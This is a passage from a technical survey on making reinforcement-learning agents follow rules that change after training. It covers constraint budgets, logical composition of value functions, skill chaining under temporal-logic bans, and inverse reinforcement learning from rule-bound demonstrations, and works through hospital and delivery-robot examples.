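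The training method also resolves the tie between the short route and the detour, by making a mix of the two score higher than either alone. It penalises only the amount above the limit and gives no credit for staying below it. Suppose the limit is an average of three loud seconds and each extra second carries a penalty of 1. Always taking the short route then scores 10 − 3 = 7, and always taking the detour also scores 7. Taking each route half the time scores 8.5, the highest possible. This even mix is best for any penalty above the correct multiplier of 0.5, so training doesn't have to find the exact value.

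Moeini and colleagues prove that if such training converges, it converges to a best policy within the budget, but they don't prove that it converges. Their practical version penalises each attempt that exceeds the budget, which is stricter than requiring the average to stay within it.

### Reuse or retraining in advance

Entering a new limit counts as reuse without retraining, but it works only because the agent trained for a range of limits beforehand. Engineers have therefore done part of the retraining work in advance, which lets the agent make its mistakes in simulation, or learn from old recordings, before the new limit applies.

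Training in advance prepares a policy only for the changes that the engineers planned for. They can repeal a rule by entering a very high limit, provided that training included limits loose enough to have no effect. Changing the task is harder, because CCPO, GAS and CORMA each learn for one reward function, whereas a library with successor features can accept new reward weights immediately. A new kind of rule would need its own input. In CORMA, adding one means retraining the action network, which took 11.6 of the 13.6 training hours that Ni and colleagues report.

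A library of stored policies also needs less planning for changes to a limit, since SFT-CoP estimates the multiplier only once the new limit is known. But a policy that takes the limit as an input can learn behaviour suited to each limit, which the library may not contain. GAS earned more reward than CAPS at similar or permitted levels of cost, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gain to using the limit as an input.

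If the policy exceeds a limit, CCPO does not correct the error during operation, whereas a multiplier that kept adjusting would respond to the excess. An engineer can make a rough correction by hand. If the robot averages 5 units of noise with the input set to 4, the engineer can enter 3 and measure again, as long as 3 is within the range the robot trained on.

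## Combining value functions with "and", "or" and "not"

Some rules are conditions that a delivery either meets or doesn't. For example, the council might let robots leave parcels only at drop-off points that are both covered and staffed. If a robot has one value function for reaching covered points and another for reaching staffed ones, combining the two doesn't work in general, because each is correct only if the robot goes on to follow that function's own policy.

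### Why ordinary value functions don't combine

Suppose two customers live in opposite directions from a crossroads, and the robot has time to reach only one of them. Each delivery earns 10, so each customer's value function assigns 10 to driving to the crossroads. The sum is 20, but the robot can collect only 10. A robot that adds the two value functions will therefore choose the crossroads over a locker that serves both customers and earns 7 for each, or 14 in total.

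Representing "and" by taking the smaller of the two values has a different problem. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) explain in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary value function describes only the nearest goal. If the nearest covered point is an unstaffed bus shelter and the nearest staffed point is an open-air market stall, neither value function holds any information about the library, the only point that is both covered and staffed.

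There are two easy exceptions. Values can be added correctly when they all refer to the same policy, which is why an agent can weight and sum successor features. If the robot may end at either of two kinds of goal, and each move has only one possible result, the larger of the two ordinary values is correct because the robot can go to the better goal.

### Keeping a value for every goal

To handle "and" and "not" as well, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the value function an extra input, the goal $g$. $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for a robot heading for $g$. During training, the robot receives a heavy penalty for ending at any goal other than $g$, so it learns a route to every goal, including those that its current task doesn't reward. To act, it takes the action with the highest value across all goals.

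Three formulas then combine tasks $A$ and $B$:

$$\bar Q_{A\text{ and }B}=\min(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B),\qquad \bar Q_{A\text{ or }B}=\max(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B),$$

$$\bar Q_{\text{not }A}=(\bar Q_{\text{all}}+\bar Q_{\text{none}})-\bar Q_A.$$

Here $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ belongs to a task that rewards every goal and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$ to one that rewards none.

In the next table, a suitable drop-off point scores 10, an unsuitable one scores 0, and each minute of driving subtracts 1. The library is covered and staffed, the shelter is only covered, the stall is only staffed, and the gatepost is neither.

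| Goal | Minutes away | Covered | Staffed | Covered and staffed | Covered or staffed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Bus shelter | 2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Market stall | 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Gatepost | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |

For "covered and staffed" the robot goes to the library, which it would not have chosen for either task alone.

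The formulas work because each value is the final reward minus the penalty for the route. The penalty for the route to the library is 6 in every task, so the formulas change only the final reward. The proof therefore requires all tasks to share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and their rewards to differ only at the goals. The usual laws of logic all hold only if there are also just two possible final rewards.

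The result is still a preference, not a strict rule. If the library were 12 minutes away, its value would be −2, and the robot would leave the parcel at the gatepost, which has a value of −1. It would also leave the parcel there if given a contradictory order such as "covered and not covered". Engineers can prevent the first error by making the reward for a suitable goal larger than the penalty for any detour, and the second by checking that at least one goal satisfies the order.

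### Sixteen tasks from two

Two yes-or-no properties can distinguish four goals, and any of the 16 sets of those goals can be a task. In general, $K$ base tasks can distinguish $2^K$ goals and give up to $2^{2^K}$ combined tasks.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with a goal in each. The agent learned to reach the two top rooms and the two left rooms, and could then solve all 16 tasks optimally without further training. Learning values for every goal took more experience than learning ordinary values, but only by a constant factor. In a second test, using images from a video game, the agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

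The agent does not even need to learn the base tasks. In the table, the library is always worth either 4 or −6, depending only on whether it is a desired goal in the task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this holds for every goal, so the agent needs only $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$. A program works out which goals satisfy the expression, then uses the first function for those and the second for the rest. In their experiments, which ranged from grids to simulated robots, learning additional base tasks did not improve final performance. Changing a rule about where the robot may finish then only requires editing a list of permitted goals.

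### When actions have uncertain results

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also show why the proof needs actions to have deterministic outcomes. Their example, with the rewards multiplied by eight, could describe delivering a parcel that either of two neighbours might accept. Driving it to a chosen neighbour costs 4. A courier costs 1 but takes it to one of the two at random. The delivery earns 8 if that neighbour wants the parcel and 0 otherwise.

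If only the first neighbour is acceptable, driving there is worth 4 and the courier is worth 8/2 − 1 = 3. If either neighbour is acceptable, driving is worth 4 and the courier is worth 7. But the robot will never call the courier, because for each goal separately, the courier has an even chance of going to the wrong neighbour. With $n$ goals, there can be a different best action for each of the $2^n-1$ possible sets of wanted goals, so no small collection of stored policies will always be enough.

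In practice, the combined policies remained optimal or very close to it when Nangue Tasse and colleagues made some moves in the four rooms go astray at random. In the 2026 tests with up to 16 goals, performance was also near-optimal when moves rarely went astray, but fell when half of them did. The researchers retrained the value functions for each level of randomness, so outdated values don't explain the drop.

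The original formulas did worse than the list of goals, especially in expressions with many "nots". A minimum or maximum always returns one of the stored estimates, but "not" adds and subtracts three of them, so their errors can accumulate. In the 16-goal test with half of all moves going astray, the original method scored 0.51 less than the list when "not" applied to 20–40% of the terms, and 1.34 less when it applied to 60–80%. These differences are large, since reaching a wanted goal was worth 2, and they matter for safety rules because a ban is a "not". Applying the "not" to the list of goals avoids this source of error.

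### Turning instructions into expressions

The rule still has to be written as a logical expression. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated agent picked up objects, following instructions such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball". The objects came in six colours and three shapes, and the agent had nine value functions, one for each colour and one for each shape. The 162 instructions included eight for each of the 18 pairs of a colour and a shape, and 18 about a single property.

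The value functions had labels such as "Symbol_3", which gave the language model, GPT-4, no indication of what each function did. For each instruction, GPT-4 proposed ten expressions, and the agent tried each one 100 times. If an expression succeeded at least 92 times, it became an example to help the model with later instructions.

After 600,000 steps of this, the agent succeeded 92% of the time, as often as an agent with the correct expressions. A single network trained on all the instructions reached about 80% after 21 million steps. Preparing the nine value functions had taken 19 million steps, so the total training was similar. But when the agent learned from only half the instructions, it did about as well on the other half, while the single network did clearly worse on instructions it hadn't seen.

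The translation can be the weak point. The agent did no better than the single network when the less capable GPT-3.5 did the translating, although the value functions were the same. The test for accepting an expression is too lenient for a safety rule, because an expression can pass if the agent picks up a forbidden object in eight of 100 attempts. The agent may also break a rule while trying out a wrong expression.

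### Rules about the route

All 162 instructions concern which object the agent ends up holding, whereas "never pass through the ward" is a rule about the route. Suppose the robot works inside the hospital, and the shortest way from the kitchen to the pharmacy crosses a ward. The expression "pharmacy and not ward" doesn't change the route, because a robot standing in the pharmacy satisfies it however it got there. Engineers can't add a penalty for crossing the ward either, because the algebra requires rewards away from the goals to be the same in every task.

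*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) turns a rule about the robot's route into a rule about its destination by adding a record of broken constraints to the robot's state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. Reaching the pharmacy after crossing the ward is then a different goal from reaching it without crossing the ward, so the algebra can reward the second and not the first.

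For a task with several stages, an engineer writes the task in temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. For example, the robot must eventually collect the medicine, then eventually reach the desk, and never enter a ward. A program converts this into a small state machine that keeps track of the current stage. A planning step picks the next condition to meet and the constraints to respect on the way, and the robot combines its value functions accordingly, without changing its learned weights. When the robot meets the condition, the state machine moves to the next stage.

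The robot needs a good deal of preparation before such a rule arrives:

- It must be able to detect each condition that a rule might mention, such as being in a ward.
- It must learn goal-indexed values with the record of broken constraints already in its state.
- It must learn to reach the different combinations of conditions and broken constraints, of which there can be as many as $2^{n+m}$ for $n$ conditions and $m$ constraints.

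In one experiment, an agent in a grid office could detect ten conditions, but its only constraint concerned breaking decorations. If a later rule banned it from crossing room B, it could recognise the room, but its value functions would not distinguish routes through the room from routes around it. It would need new training, even though it can already detect everything the rule mentions.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the robot will complete the task and respect the constraints, provided that actions are deterministic and every condition the machine uses is achievable from every state. The proof doesn't apply to a pharmacy whose only door opens onto the ward, because the robot can't leave without entering the ward. The robot may also take longer than necessary, because it picks the best behaviour for each stage separately.

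In the grid office, agents delivered coffee and mail and patrolled rooms without breaking decorations. They performed close to the optimum without training on these tasks, whereas standard Q-learning never learned the longest one. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated the office tests, the success rate rose to 100% once the value functions were trained enough.

The method was less reliable when the agent worked from images. In one task, the agent had to keep picking up blue objects or squares, but never blue squares. Average returns were close to optimal, but on the two tasks with the hardest constraints, small errors in the separate skills compounded and sometimes made the agent fail. Average returns don't show how often the agent broke a rule.

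### Averaging two value functions

The algebra requires the reward along the way to be the same in every task, but in many cases it differs. A robot arm might collect one reward for moving towards its target and another for keeping clear of an obstacle. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) trains a value function for each such task with a bonus for randomness, then averages the value functions. The policy for a value function $Q$ chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Averaging two value functions therefore gives each action a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two old policies, so the new policy favours actions that are reasonably likely under both.

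In a simulation, one policy pushed a cylinder to a vertical line and another pushed it to a horizontal line. The combined policy pushed it to the point where the lines crossed. For three such points, it missed by an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on those points.

A real robot arm then had to stack Lego blocks behind an obstacle. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in three of ten attempts. A second policy, which avoided the obstacle, never stacked the blocks. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts. However, the avoidance policy had trained with that same fixed obstacle and with a reward for approaching the target block. The test shows that two skills trained in advance can be combined, but not that the arm can avoid an obstacle it has never trained with. The method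 needs no new trials, but it isn't strictly reuse without retraining, because it trains a new network on old data to turn the averaged values into actions.

Averaging is also a weaker kind of "and", because a point with only one of the two properties still gets half the reward, which is 5 in the drop-off example. If the library were eight minutes away, its value would be 10 − 8 = 2 and the bus shelter's would be 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot would use the unstaffed shelter. With the minimum, it would still go to the library.

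The average can be too high for the same reason as at the crossroads: it assumes the robot can follow both policies at once. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that it is never too low, and that the overestimate is at most the worst-case total future disagreement between the two policies. They measure disagreement with the Rényi divergence, which is infinite for two policies that never act at random, unless the policies are identical. This is why the bonus for randomness is important.

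### When the best behaviour lies elsewhere

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this overestimate leads the agent to the wrong place. In one corner of a grid, some squares give a reward of 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, and others nearby do the reverse. Squares in the opposite corner give 0.75 on both tasks. If a new task weights the two rewards equally, a square in the first corner gives 0.5 and one in the opposite corner gives 0.75.

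Averaging and generalised policy improvement (GPI) both perform poorly here. Both stored policies go to the first corner, and averaging their value functions scores that corner as if the agent could earn 1 on both tasks at once. GPI correctly values each stored policy at 0.5 per step in that corner, but neither policy heads for the opposite corner, so the agent has little reason to go there.

Hunt and colleagues correct the average by subtracting a learned term $C_b$, where $b$ is the weight of the first task:

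$$Q_b = b\,Q_1+(1-b)\,Q_2-C_b$$

$$C_b(s,a)=-\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C_b(s',a')/\alpha}\Bigr]$$

If the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ always agree, the sum is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no correction. If one policy turns left 99% of the time and the other turns right 99% of the time, then with equal weights and no later disagreement, the sum is about 0.2 and the correction is about $1.6\,\alpha\gamma$. The exponential carries later disagreements back to earlier steps, so the agent can allow for a conflict before it reaches the point where the policies disagree.

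The researchers prove that with an exact correction the agent recovers the best policy for the combined task, including the bonus for randomness. The grid experiments covered three situations:

| Stored policies | Averaging | GPI | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goes left, the other right | Doesn't commit to a direction | Good | Optimal |
| One goes left, the other up | Good | Often misses the chance to do both | Optimal |
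| Both go to the corner with separate rewards | Poor | Poor | Optimal |

The third situation was also tested in harder simulations with continuous movement. The corrected method reached the shared reward when controlling either a point on a plane or a jointed arm, while averaging and GPI mostly did not. With a four-legged robot, GPI also reached it almost every time, but averaging still failed.

The agent has to learn the correction from stored experience before the combined task arrives, for each pair of policies and every weight $b$. A new weighting of that pair then needs no further training. Combining more than two tasks makes the correction much harder to learn.

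Adding a new rule is harder than changing the weights. The weights can't be negative, so the robot can't turn a policy for visiting the ward into one for avoiding it. It must learn a separate avoidance policy, then a correction for each stored policy it combines with the new one.

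## Chaining learned skills when a route or step is forbidden

A hospital robot that delivers medicine can treat the trip as a chain of skills: drive to the pharmacy, collect the box, ride the lift, drive to the desk. If a new rule forbids one of these steps, or the route between two of them, the robot may be able to keep the other skills and chain them differently. That works only if each skill ends where the next one can start.

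### What an option contains

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formally defined a skill as an option, a triple $(\mathcal{I},\pi,\beta)$. The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the robot can start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it then follows, and $\beta$ is the probability of stopping at each point. In the general version, $\pi$ and $\beta$ can depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing earlier (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, *The Option Keyboard*, 2021).

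A planner can treat a whole option as a single move if it knows the option's expected reward and where it is likely to end. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore also stores the expected discounted reward $R_o(s)$ from starting option $o$ in state $s$, and the probability $T_o(s'|s)$ of ending in each state $s'$, discounted by the time the option takes. Suppose riding the lift takes three steps, each with a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The lift option's reward is then −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the value of anything after the ride is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729.

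### Blocking a door while keeping the old values

The simplest way to enforce a ban is to filter the forbidden action out of the policy's output before it reaches the motors. The stored values don't change, so the robot can get stuck.

Suppose the robot is in cell X, four steps from its goal through a door. The only other route takes ten steps, first to the neighbouring cell Y and then along a one-way corridor. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a goal $n$ steps away is worth $0.9^n$. The robot learned its values before the hospital banned the door.

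| Choice | Stored value | Correct value under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| At X, go through the door | 0.66 | Forbidden |
| At X, go to Y | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| At Y, return to X | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| At Y, take the corridor | 0.39 | 0.39 |

At X, the filter blocks the door, so the robot goes to Y. At Y, the stored values favour returning to X, by 0.59 to 0.39, so the robot goes back, finds the door blocked and heads for Y again. It repeats this loop without ever breaking the rule or reaching the goal. The 0.59 is out of date because it was calculated on the assumption that the robot would use the door once it was back at X.

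Replanning fixes this by recalculating each cell's value from its neighbours' values, leaving out the door. In the first round, X falls to 0.53 and Y to 0.48, since each cell's best move still leads to the other. In the second round, they fall to 0.43 and 0.39. In the third, X falls to 0.35, so returning to X from Y is worth only 0.31, and the robot takes the corridor instead. Replanning requires a map of the building but no new trips.

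A penalty can also break the loop if the robot recorded door crossings as one of its features and has a stored policy for the detour. Suppose each crossing has a penalty of 1. From Y, the crossing comes one step later, so the penalty is discounted to 0.9, and returning to X to use the door scores 0.59 − 0.9 = −0.31. The corridor still scores 0.39. Successor features include later steps, so the penalty affects the robot's choice at Y, whereas the filter affects only its choice at the door.

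### Blending skills by weight

The Option Keyboard takes its name from an analogy of Sutton's, in which each basic skill is a piano key and a combination of skills is a chord. Each skill has its own reward, separate from the reward for the task. Barreto and colleagues also add a "stop" action with its own reward, and an option ends when that reward is greater than what the agent can expect from continuing. The skill's reward therefore determines where the option can start, what the agent does during it, and when it stops.

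The agent learns the value of every basic option under every basic skill's reward, which takes $d^2$ value functions for $d$ skills. Without further training, it can then evaluate all the options under any weighted sum of those rewards and choose actions by generalised policy improvement. Equal weights on walking and grasping favour doing both at once, while a negative weight on grasping favours walking without picking anything up.

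A separate learner, called the player, chooses the weights and picks new ones whenever the blended option stops. It learns to do this by trial and error for each task, so the agent reuses its skills but relearns how to chain them.

In one experiment, an agent had to keep two nutrients within set ranges by collecting food on a grid. It had one skill for seeking each nutrient and could weight each skill by −1, 0 or 1. The researchers tested two scenarios with different target ranges. The skills on their own were far more useful in one scenario than in the other, but an agent that could blend them did well in both.

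In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and had to reach a target that kept moving. Blending these skills let it walk in the directions between, and it did better than a player restricted to the original three. Generalised policy improvement also outperformed adding the skills' value functions. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that designers had to specify the basic skills by hand in this early work. It then combines the keyboard with skills that an agent discovers for itself.

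Neither experiment included a safety condition. If a rule forbids a particular blend, an engineer can delete its weights from the player's list, and the stored skill values remain valid. But the player's own values may still depend on using that blend later, just as the value of Y depended on the door. The player would then have to learn or plan again. The remaining blends could also still produce the forbidden behavior on the way to another goal.

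### Reordering skills to meet a formula

The Logical Options Framework uses a planner instead of the player. An engineer writes the task in temporal logic, and the method separates required events, such as visiting the pharmacy and then the desk, from forbidden ones, such as entering a ward. The agent learns one option for each place it may have to visit, and a state machine tracks the current stage of the task, $f$.

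If no outside event interrupts the task and every stage counts equally, the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(f,s,o)=R_o(s)+\sum_{s'}T_o(s'|s)\,V(f',s'),$$

where $f'$ is the stage after the option ends in $s'$, and $V$ is the value of the best option available there. This is the same kind of calculation that freed the robot from its loop, with whole skills in place of single steps.

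When the order of visits changes, the agent keeps its options and repeats only this calculation. In tests with a delivery grid and two simulated robot arms, Araki and colleagues found that the planner could find the best plan for a new task in 10 to 50 rounds, without new experience. Learning the original policies took tens of thousands of steps. The tasks included visiting places in sequence, choosing between two places and skipping a delivery after a cancellation. A simpler planner that always took the shortest next step needed no recalculation, but it sometimes made the whole trip longer by starting with the nearest errand.

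Prohibitions are much harder to change because they are part of the skills. The agent learns each option with penalties for entering forbidden places, and Araki and colleagues state that these safety rules, unlike the required visits, can't be recombined. If the hospital closes a ward after training, the planner can reorder the visits, but the robot will still drive through the ward to reach the pharmacy until someone retrains that option. If the hospital reopens a ward that the robot was trained to avoid, the robot will keep taking the long way round.

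The robot may also enter the ward despite having trained with the rule. The penalty for entering is finite, while failing to finish the task carries an infinite one under the conditions the researchers use to guarantee completion. If the pharmacy's only door opens onto the ward, or if a detour would lose more reward than the penalty, the best policy is to enter the ward despite the penalty. Araki and colleagues suggest ending the attempt at the first violation if safety matters more, but the robot is then no longer guaranteed to complete the task.

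To simplify chaining, the theory assumes that every option can start anywhere and that each one ends in a single known state, so the planner knows where the next option will begin. The second assumption did not hold for the arms, because their targets were small regions instead of points. A rival method that learned a separate policy for each stage of the task eventually earned more reward with the arms. The researchers suggest that this method could move the arm through one target in a way that helped it reach the next.

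Later work tries to extract reusable skills from policies an agent learned for other formulas. *LTL-Transfer* (2022) splits these policies into options, each of which handles one transition between stages, and recombines them for new tasks.

### Policies that take the formula as an input

A policy can take a formula as an input, just as CCPO takes a limit. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a policy. After every step, a program rewrites the formula so that only the unfinished part remains. At the pharmacy, "reach the pharmacy, then the desk" becomes "reach the desk". "Stay out of the ward until you reach the pharmacy" does not change while the robot is in the corridor, but it becomes true at the pharmacy and false in the ward. In training, the agent receives a reward of 1 when its formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and the attempt ends in either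 case.

In the tests, the agent moved around a grid of letters. It had to reach some letters in a given order while avoiding others, and the forbidden letters changed as the task progressed. There were over 970 million possible tasks, so most test formulas were new to the agent. Its average reward was 0.98 both on formulas like those in training and on sequences up to twice as long. It fell to 0.57 when the agent had to follow three sequences in parallel, after training on at most two.

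Since running out of time scores 0 and a violation scores −1, an average of 0.57 means the agent broke the formula in at most 21.5% of attempts. The average doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from violations.

A policy given the whole formula can avoid dead ends that a policy given one step at a time can't. In another example from Vaezipoor and colleagues, two rooms each contain a blue square. One also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent told only to reach blue has no reason to prefer the correct room, so it succeeds half the time, while an agent given the whole formula can always succeed.

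*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) gives separate skills the same foresight, by telling each option which subgoals come after its own. Not every later method looks ahead like this. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compare five methods for following new formulas on navigation and robot-arm tasks:

| Method | What guides the policy |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole remaining formula |
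| GCRL-LTL | A sequence of subgoals chosen by a heuristic |
| RAD-embeddings | A learned summary of the state machine for the formula |
| DeepLTL | A learned summary of the sequence of subgoals |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only |

Giving the policy only the current subgoal helps with new rules, because the policy receives even a very long formula as a series of familiar subgoals. But its input would then contain no information about the locked rooms. Researchers are still looking for better ways to represent formulas, as in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026).

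With these methods, an engineer can add a ban by editing the formula, which the Logical Options Framework doesn't allow. But the ban must concern something the agent can already detect. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained with a fixed set of events and assumed the detectors make no mistakes. They report only preliminary experiments with new events.

Writing a rule in temporal logic doesn't by itself make it replaceable after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also write safety rules as formulas, but they convert violations into penalties during training. This reduced violations in a simulated driving environment and others. The rules shape the policy's weights, so changing a formula afterwards does not change the policy's behaviour.

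### When one skill leaves the next unable to start

Chains of learned skills often fail on real robots and in realistic simulations, even when no rule has changed. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Recursia, a system in which a language model writes and repairs a shared set of robot programs after failures on practice tasks. The researchers then freeze the programs and test them on new sequences.

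One repair raised the robot's success at switching on a stove from 0 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, in both sets of practice tasks the researchers used to judge repairs. But the robot still failed all ten attempts at the longer task of switching on the stove and then placing a pan. In the runs the researchers inspected, the stove was on, but the robot lost the pan after trying to grasp it, and other possible grasps were out of the arm's reach.

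The pan skill may have been poor on its own, so this isn't clear evidence of a chaining problem. More convincing evidence comes from a second case, in which the robot had to put a mug on a plate and then place a pudding beside it. The mug was on the plate at the end of all ten attempts, but the robot completed both steps only once. In one failed attempt, the vision software could no longer find the pudding. In another task, the robot put a bowl in a drawer but couldn't close the drawer because the software failed to find the part it needed.

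Chen and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\text{Post}_i \not\Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{i+1},$$

meaning that skill $i$ can achieve its goal without meeting the conditions that skill $i+1$ needs to start. In terms of options, the first one can end in a state outside the second one's starting set $\mathcal{I}$. The banned door creates a similar gap. The old policy for Y assumes that a robot at X can continue through the door, but under the ban it can't. A ban can also move the gap elsewhere. If a rule makes the robot approach a table from the other side, the robot may arrive with the next object hidden from its camera or beyond its reach.

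Recursia adds handoffs, programs that check the next skill's conditions and try to restore them, for example by moving the gripper away before the next grasp. With a physical arm, the finished system succeeded in 67% of attempts on three new combinations of familiar actions, compared with 27% for a system that recorded its experience as written advice. Its success rate ranged from 100% for placing a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl to 20% for putting two objects in one basket. In the version the paper documents, the handoff program started the next step even if its check of the last placement had failed.

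Repairing a shared skill can also break chains that used to work. One proposed change raised successes on a set of practice tasks from 7 to 11 out of 50, but the robot then failed a basket task from two starting positions it had previously handled. Chen and colleagues rejected the change for that reason. An engineer who retrains a skill to obey a new ban would need to run the same sort of test on every chain that uses that skill.

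*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) chains steps without a planner or explicit handoffs. It trains a network to give similar internal representations to situations that follow one another, so that a robot arm can pursue a distant goal through familiar steps. The arm succeeded in 88.9% of attempts when it had to do several similar things in any order, but in only 60% when a later step depended on an earlier one, such as opening a drawer before taking something out. The best competing methods reached 30% and 33.3%. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but a drop is expected if the state between steps matters.

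A robot has to notice when the situation changes during a task. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) train each skill to predict conditions such as "the door is open" along with the robot's movements. A standard planner uses these predictions to choose the next skill. In one simulated run, the robot opened a door so that it could push a block through and line it up with a marker. The researchers closed the door while the robot was pushing the block. The robot detected the change, replanned, reopened the door and finished the task.

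This shows recovery in a single run, and Quartey and colleagues give no success rate for such recoveries. They also had to write the planner's list of conditions and skill effects by hand. A closed door also differs from a forbidden one because the robot should open a closed door. To enforce a ban, an engineer would have to delete the door-opening skill from the planner's list and make sure no other skill uses the door. The planner could then look for another route and, if there was none, report that no plan exists, instead of sending the robot back and forth between X and Y.

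## Rewards learned from behaviour that was already under rules

The methods so far need someone to write down the reward, which can be hard. A human courier may be unable to say how many seconds of delay a smoother road is worth, but the courier's driving shows it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded behaviour that would explain that behaviour, and a robot can then optimise that reward.

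If the couriers drove under a noise order, their behaviour reflects the order as well as their preferences. A learner that doesn't separate the two will build part of the order into the robot's reward, and that part will remain after the council repeals the order.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even without rules, behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a reward. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Researchers usually exclude this solution by assuming that the demonstrator also earns a small bonus for acting at random. The demonstrator then takes better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better they are.

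Many rewards still remain. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier result about how many. Let $\pi$ be any policy that gives every action some probability, and let $\alpha$ be the weight of the bonus. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

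makes $\pi$ the best policy. The learner can therefore choose one number $v(s)$ freely for every state, and more data from the same expert in the same conditions won't narrow the choice.

The terms in $v$ don't change how the robot behaves. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 10 on a bridge and 0 everywhere else. Driving onto the bridge then lowers the robot's reward by 9. Driving off one step later raises it by 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two amounts cancel.

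The penalty and the later reward that offsets it cancel only under the old dynamics. Suppose a barrier now stops the robot at the bridge half the time. The robot loses 9 in reward at every attempt but regains it after only half of them, so each attempt lowers its total reward by an extra 4.5 on average. The robot may then take a detour that the expert would never have taken.

### How a rule can outlast its repeal

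Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with one state and two actions to show what a rule adds to the problem. The actions could be a quiet detour and a loud short route. The expert's true rewards for them are 0 and 2, and a rule caps the second action at three quarters of all choices.

With a bonus weight of 1, an expert under no rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The short route's reward is 2 higher than the detour's, so the expert would take it on $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%, of trips, but the rule limits it to 75%. A learner that ignores the rule infers from the resulting three-to-one odds that the short route's reward is only $\log 3$, or about 1.1, higher. The remaining 0.9 of the true gap is the rule's multiplier.

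A learner that takes the rule into account can't recover the gap either. The expert might have taken the short route more often without the rule, so any gap of 1.1 or more fits the data. The table shows how often a robot would take the short route if it optimised each reward under a different cap.

| Cap on the short route | Gap of 1.1 (rule ignored) | Gap of 2 (true) | Gap of 5 (also fits) |
|---|---|---|---|
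| 3/4, as in the data | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| None, after a repeal | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| 4/5 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the council repeals the rule, a robot that learned from the capped data without allowing for the cap keeps obeying it. A robot whose learner allowed for the cap but settled on a gap of 5 uses the short route too much. If the council tightens the cap to 1/2, all three rewards lead to the same behaviour, because under each of them the robot would exceed 1/2 if there were no cap.

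Tightening a limit is safe beyond this example if it is the only limit and the dynamics stay the same. A stricter limit never lowers the multiplier, so the penalty in the inferred reward is no larger than the new limit requires, and the robot's training can add the rest. This can fail with two limits. A stricter speed limit might make the robot so quiet that the noise limit no longer restricts it, but the inferred reward would still penalise noise.

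### When a learned reward transfers

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove when an inferred reward is guaranteed to give the right behaviour under every possible limit, including no limit, and under all dynamics close to the original ones. This holds if and only if every reward the learner might return equals the expert's reward plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the original limits leave some slack and that the bonus for randomness is strong enough to keep every action in use.

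The requirement holds however small the changes in dynamics are. The proof uses two slightly different sets of dynamics, and any reward that works in both must match the true one up to a constant. Deposits like the one at the bridge change the reward by more than a constant, so the theorem rules out this kind of transfer when the learner may return any reward and there is more than one state.

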